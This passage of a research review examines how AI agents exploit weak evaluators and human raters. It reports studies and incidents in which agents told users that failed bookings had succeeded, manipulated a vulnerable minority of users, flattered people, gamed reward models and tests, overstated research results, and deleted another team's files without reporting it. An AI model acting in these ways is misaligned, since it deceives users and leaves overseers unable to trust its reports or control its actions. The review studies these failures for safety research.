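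This measure resembles the share of approval that comes from wrong answers, but it counts only newly gained approval. The initial 39% probably comes largely from GPT-4o-mini's ordinary errors, so the rise from that level is better evidence that the agent adapted to the evaluator. The share could also be equal across agent sizes even if larger agents both met more criteria honestly and received more false credit.

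Changing the evaluator had a much larger effect. The table shows results for the agent with 7 billion parameters.

| Evaluator and subject | Criteria wrongly credited before training | Wrong share of new credit during training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 10.3% | 39% → 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 19.8% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

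GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited two to four times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B before training, and about seven times as many during training. A test on an untrained agent's answers can therefore understate how much worse a weak evaluator will do than a strong one once an agent trains against it. On a separate medical benchmark, the agent trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving.

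Using a stronger evaluator did not compensate for flawed criteria. Even when GPT-OSS-120B was the evaluator in training, judges using the criteria preferred the trained agent's answers, while judges without them preferred the original agent's. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise. As in the traffic task, the agent did well on what the reward measured and worse on what the reward left out.

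### Errors an agent can find

An evaluator's error rate matters less than whether the agent can learn to trigger its errors, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of automatic evaluators in training. When errors are random, the strength of the training signal is proportional to *t* − *f*, where *t* and *f* are the rates at which the evaluator accepts right and wrong answers. In one experiment cited in the review, researchers reversed the reward on 40% of the questions, which left *t* − *f* at only 20 percentage points. The agent still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct.

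The signal can also weaken without any manipulation. Zhou, Xu and colleagues measured false acceptance rates of 32% for a weak agent and 83% for a strong one. If the evaluator accepted 90% of correct solutions from both, *t* − *f* would be 58 points for the weak agent and 7 for the strong one, so the strong agent could learn very little from the evaluator's feedback.

Errors that the agent can trigger are far more damaging. In another experiment in the review, Egashira and colleagues planted a flaw that agents could easily learn to exploit, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the flaw. When a planted flaw worked only half the time, the agent did not learn to exploit it. Agents too weak to produce the output that triggers a flaw cannot exploit it either.

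Agent size may have made no difference in the medical experiment because most of GPT-4o-mini's wrong credits came from reading the criteria too leniently, which any fluent agent can exploit. An agent's ability should matter more when a flaw is hard to find, as it seems to have been in the traffic task. But Gupta and Joshi found that researchers rarely train agents with more than 32 billion parameters in such studies, so there is little evidence about flaws that only the most capable models could find.

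Comparing finished models from different developers does not fill this gap. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, notes that such models also differ in training, prompts and tasks. It cites a comparison within one model family in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in its tasks 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero, a variant with additional reinforcement learning, 13.9%.

### Larger and better-informed evaluators

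Larger evaluators helped in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where every reward model had the same design and learned from the same standard. Size is a poor guide to how well reward models from different developers resist exploitation. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight such models, with 0.6 billion to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to exploit reward models. The largest model did worse than several much smaller ones on most kinds of exploit.

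How much an evaluator has learned about people's preferences also limits what training can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model training as choosing among possible answers whose true quality varies with standard deviation σ. They prove that the average gain in true quality cannot exceed

σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}).

Here *K* is the KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the evaluator, and *p* is the fraction of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, more optimization no longer raises the limit, although measured reward can keep rising. The limit applies to what training adds, so a more able agent can still start with better answers.

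They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter model as the standard and evaluators with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters, but did not vary the size of the agent. The peak gain in true reward grew roughly in line with √log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log *M* by only about 40%, so collecting more human judgements is a slow way to support more optimization.

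An agent can also improve under a much smaller evaluator. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a single run in which an agent with 6.9 billion parameters trained against a reward model with 1 billion. The win rate of the agent's summaries, as judged by a separate model, rose from 46.4% to 87.3%. The gap can matter less if the evaluator's tools improve with the agent. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) gave evaluators a lie detector that read the agent's internal activity and caught 99% of lies. With its help, undetected deception fell from 34% for agents with 1 billion parameters to 14% for those with 405 billion.

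### How much of the reward came from wording

Rewording an agent's answers and scoring them again is a direct way to measure how much reward the agent earns through wording. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Under Attack* with a 1.5-billion-parameter agent they had trained on competition mathematics. The evaluator, a reward model of the same size, scored each step of a solution without checking the final answer against a key.

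On new problems, the average reward rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 afterwards, a gain of 0.395. Rewording the trained agent's solutions without changing the mathematics lowered the average to 0.472, a drop of 0.169, or 43% of the gain.

The 57% of the gain that survived rewording must have come mostly from content that looked like good reasoning but did not lead to right answers. On the training problems, the agent's accuracy never rose above about 4%, even as its reward passed 0.8. The other 43% is therefore only the share that came from style, and the agent gained a much larger share without solving the problem.

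Even the 43% is uncertain, because rewording might lower the score of any solution. Tiwari and colleagues found that rewording lowered the scores of ordinary solutions by only about 0.02 on average, but they tested this with a larger version of the evaluator. Rewording the untrained agent's solutions with the same evaluator would have been a better control.

A second evaluator, with 7 billion parameters, did even worse. The agent learned to earn a perfect reward by writing a single sentence that contained no mathematics and solved nothing. This evaluator had best resisted an earlier attack in which Tiwari and colleagues searched directly for text that would raise its scores, so resisting that attack evidently didn't guarantee that it would be reliable in training.

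The rewording experiment used an agent and an evaluator of the same size, so it does not show how the share earned by style changes with the capability gap. The agent could also solve almost none of the problems, which may matter more than the gap. Repeating the experiment with agents of several sizes, on problems that only the larger ones can solve, would separate the two effects and take fairly few resources.

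### When evaluators differ from one another

An average capability gap can hide large differences between evaluators. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the agent tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. The agent learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded.

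In another task, users talked to the agent as they would to a therapist. Williams and colleagues made only 2% of them likely to reward the agent for encouraging harmful behaviour. After training, the agent encouraged such behaviour in those users and gave the others appropriate advice. It identified the 2% from background information about each user, even when that information did not describe them as gullible.

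An example shows why such a small minority can matter. Suppose every user approves 50% of honest replies. The vulnerable 2% approve 90% of misleading replies, and everyone else approves 10%.

| Agent's strategy | Approval from the vulnerable 2% | Approval from the other 98% | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Misleads everyone | 90% | 10% | 11.6% |
| Misleads only the vulnerable | 90% | 50% | 50.8% |

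An agent that cannot tell users apart does best by being honest. One that can tell them apart gains 40 percentage points with each vulnerable user it misleads. If all users were alike and approved 11.6% of misleading replies, the average would be the same, but the agent would never gain by misleading them. The benefit of misleading users therefore depends on how much evaluators differ and how well the agent can tell them apart, as well as on how easily they are misled on average.

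Averages also make this kind of manipulation hard to detect. Overall approval in the example rises by less than one percentage point. If a researcher showed the misleading replies to randomly chosen users, those users would approve 11.6% of them, whereas the users who actually received the replies approved 90%. In the experiment with 2% vulnerable users, standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between the trained agent and the original.

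Removing bad examples from the training data helped only sometimes. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini filter out harmful conversations in the booking task, the agent stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking.

The evidence is limited because the users were simulated and the researchers chose how the vulnerable ones would respond. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but the experiments do not show whether larger agents are better at finding vulnerable users. They probably would be, since finding these users requires inferring who is vulnerable from small clues in a conversation.

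Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to target because the agent usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its output. It can learn only what works on raters in general, unless the rater is also the person talking to it. Using several models as judges offers similar protection only if they make different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models made such similar errors that their verdicts were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

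## What deployed systems show

Far more people judge deployed AI systems than take part in any experiment, and they differ from one another in ways that simulated users only imitate. But when someone prefers one chatbot's reply to another's, usually nobody checks whether the preferred reply was right, so these data cannot be used to calculate a false acceptance rate or the share of approvals that went to wrong answers. They can still show what kinds of answers people reward, and sometimes what happens when a developer trains a model on those preferences.

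### Style and substance in public votes

Chatbot Arena, the voting website that Engels and colleagues used to rate general ability, later became LMArena. It turns visitors' votes between two unnamed models' answers into ratings by giving every model a strength. If *s* is the strength of model A minus that of model B, the chance that A wins the vote is

1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)),

which is the Elo formula on a different scale. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the research group that started the site, explains how to separate a model's style from this strength. The chance that A wins becomes

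1 / (1 + e^(−(*s* + γ*z*))),

where *z* measures how much longer A's answer is than B's, and γ is how strongly length sways the vote. Fitting *s* and γ together estimates how the models would compare if their answers were equally long. The full version has a *z* and a γ for each of four features: length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages.

To calculate *z*, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers' lengths by their sum, then puts all the features on a common scale. An answer of 40 tokens therefore counts as much longer than one of 20, while an answer of 520 tokens counts as about the same length as one of 500.

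*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emoji and tone as features, using a language model to classify the tone of each answer. The table gives γ for each feature in the two analyses.

| Feature | August 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Emoji | – | −0.004 |
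| Very positive tone | – | 0.029 |
| Positive tone | – | 0.015 |
| Neutral tone | – | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | – | −0.043 |
| Very negative tone | – | −0.003 |

Length affects votes the most by far. If the common scale is measured in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins about 56% of votes between equally strong models. An answer with one standard deviation more lists wins about 51%. Voters also prefer cheerful answers to neutral ones. Very negative answers do surprisingly well, probably because some people ask chatbots to insult them and enjoy the result.

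After adjusting for the four original features, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Opus had ranked lower mostly because of its plain formatting, since adjusting for formatting alone moved it up to 8th.

Gemini 1.5 Flash, another small model, fell from 6th to 9th. Perhaps a small model can learn to write long, tidy answers more easily than it can learn more facts. If so, style would account for a larger share of its approval than of a more able model's. But the full-sized Grok-2 also fell, from 2nd to 5th, so the difference may depend more on developers' habits than on model size.

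The style component is also a poor measure of manipulation. Working through a problem step by step makes an answer longer and often better, and LMSYS warns that its analysis cannot separate these effects. But a confident falsehood of ordinary length and format counts as substance. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Rating accuracy separately from other qualities helped model evaluators but did not significantly improve crowd workers' verdicts, which suggests that the workers missed the errors rather than just forgiving them.

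### Whether style counts for more than it did

Between the two analyses, the coefficient for length fell by about 4%, although newer models had joined the site. This change is too small to call a trend, especially since the later analysis adjusts for more features and the common scale depends on how much answers varied in length at the time.

The part of a model's rating that comes from length is γ times its average length advantage over its opponents, so even a clear change in γ would not show whether style accounts for more or less of the approval. At the 2024 value of γ, a model whose answers are one unit longer on average gains about 43 Elo points. If its rivals then halve that advantage by writing longer answers, it gains only about 22 points, even though voters care about length as much as before.

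The votes are comparisons, so gains in style that all models share cancel out, much as equal gains in persuasiveness do in a debate. If every developer doubled the length of its answers, *z* would stay the same in every contest and the ratings would not change, even if people approved many of those answers because they were long. A leaderboard can therefore show which model benefits from style, but not whether style accounts for a growing share of approval overall.

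Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, used LMArena votes to estimate how much users benefit from the available models. He attributes 61% of the average user's gain, and 71% of the gain in coding, to improvements in model intelligence. This suggests that most of what voters value has come from model ability, especially in coding, where they can check the result by running it. However, he infers the benefit from people's choices, so an answer that wins a vote by misleading someone would also count as a benefit.

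### A Llama 4 version tuned for votes

In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena. Meta had tuned it to appeal to human voters, and it ranked near the top. Meta released a different version for download, which ranked far lower once LMArena tested it. When Chen, Chiang and colleagues adjusted the rankings for style and tone, the experimental version and Grok 3 dropped, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose.

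This is a better comparison than most on the leaderboard because both versions came from the same developer and model family. It suggests that tuning can win a lot of approval with little or no added ability. But the versions may have differed in more than their appeal to voters, and the votes do not show whether the experimental version was wrong more often.

A developer can also test many versions privately and publish the one with the highest score, which may partly reflect luck. The leaderboard's operator, now called Arena, replied to critics that this adds only about 11 Elo points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. With an 11-point advantage, a model wins 51.6% of contests that would otherwise be even, and Arena says the advantage fades as new votes arrive. Arena's reply resolves the concern about luck but not the one about tuning, because a version that voters prefer for its enthusiasm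 will keep its advantage however many of them vote.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In the same month, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

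The update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory, more recent data, and a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies and so probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

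A modest change in the mix of rewards can have this effect. In an invented example, a flattering reply scores 0.2 lower than an honest one on the main reward but 0.3 higher on user ratings. If the main reward has 70% of the weight, flattery lowers the total by 0.05. If each has 50%, flattery raises the total by 0.05, and training starts to favour it, even though the agent's ability, the users and their tastes are unchanged.

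OpenAI had several chances to notice the model's sycophancy before release, but none of its pre-release checks tested for it. Its offline tests, which run the model on prepared questions about subjects such as mathematics and coding, generally looked good, and a small number of real users seemed to like the new version in a trial. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though their concerns were more about tone and style than sycophancy. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the good test and trial results despite the testers' concerns, and now calls this the wrong decision.

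Here approval apparently rose while quality fell, with no measured change in the capability gap. In both this case and that of the two GPT-4o versions whose persuasion scores differed so much, post-training seems to have been the cause. This case is therefore good evidence that training on quick verdicts can reward the wrong behaviour in a real product, but it shows almost nothing about what happens as agents become more capable than their evaluators.

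It is also a single case, reported by the company responsible. OpenAI's account gives no figures for how much approval rose, and it does not separate the effect of the new reward from those of the other changes. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". That fits Farquhar and colleagues' point that sycophancy is rewarded immediately.

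### Persuasion that nobody asked for

Flattery is only one way to influence a user. In *Spontaneous Persuasion* (April 2026), Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra examined how often models use persuasive techniques in ordinary conversations. They turned popular Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and explanations of everyday things into opening questions, then used a model playing the user to simulate 6,000 conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. For comparison, they collected 372 human replies to the same posts.

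Without being told to persuade, the models used at least one of 40 listed persuasion techniques in 7,654 of 7,657 turns, compared with 63.4% of the human replies. The models relied most on appeals to logic, which appeared in 68.9% of their turns and 22.6% of the human replies. People more often appealed to negative emotions or gave personal testimony.

These numbers are less alarming than they sound, because giving a reason for advice counts as an appeal to logic, and useful advice usually needs one. Length may also explain some of the difference. If a human reply has a 63.4% chance of containing a technique, a text made of three such replies has about a 95% chance, assuming independence. Chatbots tend to write at length, so a measure that records only whether a technique appears will make them look more persuasive.

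All five models are so close to 100% that the overall rate also cannot show whether more able models persuade more. The choice of techniques is more informative. Qwen3 used appeals to positive emotion 11 percentage points more often than average, while Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards logic and evidence. In conversations about mental health, the models used encouragement in 53.1% of turns, compared with 19.6% overall. A count of techniques cannot distinguish encouragement that a distressed person needs from the kind of validation that OpenAI had to withdraw.

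When Poungpeth and colleagues told the models to be persuasive, the models used framing more and almost stopped inviting users to think a question through. Use of the latter technique fell by 17.6 percentage points, to 3.7%. Trials that instruct a model to persuade may therefore be a poor guide to how it influences people who only want advice. The audit used simulated users and did not measure whether they changed their minds.

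### Research reports that overstate their results

An agent should gain most from misleading its evaluator when it cannot do the work and the evaluator cannot easily check it, as is often the case in original research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a new training technique. The standard was a recent human method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the paper describing that method.

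The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, but the best achieved only 15% of the human method's gain. The agents' write-ups overstated the results.

Epoch AI could tell the claims were overstated because it had measured what the agents' methods achieved. A manager who read only the write-up would have much less evidence, and might have to repeat expensive experiments to find the problem. The test does not show how many such readers would be fooled, or why the agents overstated their results. Training may have rewarded confident reports, or the agents may have misjudged their own work, as human researchers do. Distinguishing these explanations would require a before-and-after comparison like the one Wen and colleagues made.

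### Cheating and ability

Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker measures how agents behave, regardless of what they stand to gain. Its reward-hacking test gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measures the share of runs in which they cheat. The table shows results for nine of the 20 models.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
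| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The most able models do not cheat the most, so ability alone does not determine conduct. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, notes that those two models have the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability, and both are among those that cheated least. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated most, belongs to Google's line of faster and cheaper models.

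Small differences in the table may be due to chance. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so its exact rank near the top is uncertain. Chance variation of that size could not account for the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

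Much of this cheating is not manipulation as defined here. Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer as cheating, but also crossing a boundary or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case that Faisal describes, an agent told to free up space in a shared file store deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The deletion harmed the other team whether or not anyone was misled, and only the failure to file a report could have won the agent approval by hiding something.

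The rates also don't measure how much a model could gain by cheating. A model that cheats in 0.8% of runs may have had little to gain, or it may have had a lot to gain but been trained not to cheat. In the second case, the training would have worked, but the evaluator would be just as easy to mislead. And because a test counts only the cheating it detects, the measured rates for more able models will be too low if those models are better at concealing it, as the experiments with weaker evaluators give some reason to suspect.

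### Developer, training and task

These rates are not enough to conclude that ability makes agents more honest, because the seven models with the lowest rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also make the models that lead Epoch AI's index. If these two developers train harder against cheating, their models will look both more able and more honest, even if ability doesn't affect their conduct or makes it worse.

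Comparing models from one developer removes some of this confounding. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than Claude Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models cheated much less (8.0% to 19.5%) than Gemini 3.8 Flash. But developers change the training as well as the ability between releases, so an improvement may come from either. Comparing equally able models from different developers also helps. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on the index in October. If these two models cheat at rates similar to those of their close relatives, then equally able models can behave quite differently.

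The task also affects how often agents misbehave. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in 2026 and that all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked. Rates can differ even for one model on one company's tests. On Gray Swan's tests, Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 18.6% for cheating, 17.0% for sycophancy and 30.7% for dark patterns, which are designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make.

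Other agents can change an agent's behaviour without changing its ability. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

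Vaid's result is stronger evidence than any comparison between finished models, because he varied what the agents saw and kept the models the same. It also suggests that agents learn from approval even between training runs. Among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Of the agents that had seen an AI reviewer reject a cheat, 34% cheated, about the same as with an empty record.

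Tests like these use tasks that researchers designed, whereas user complaints come from ordinary use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public websites. A language model labelled 9.1% of them as sycophancy and 6.0% as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the reports or counted the uses that went well, so these percentages don't show how often agents behave this way. The reports also omit the cases most relevant to persuasion, because a user whom an agent has successfully misled has no reason to complain.
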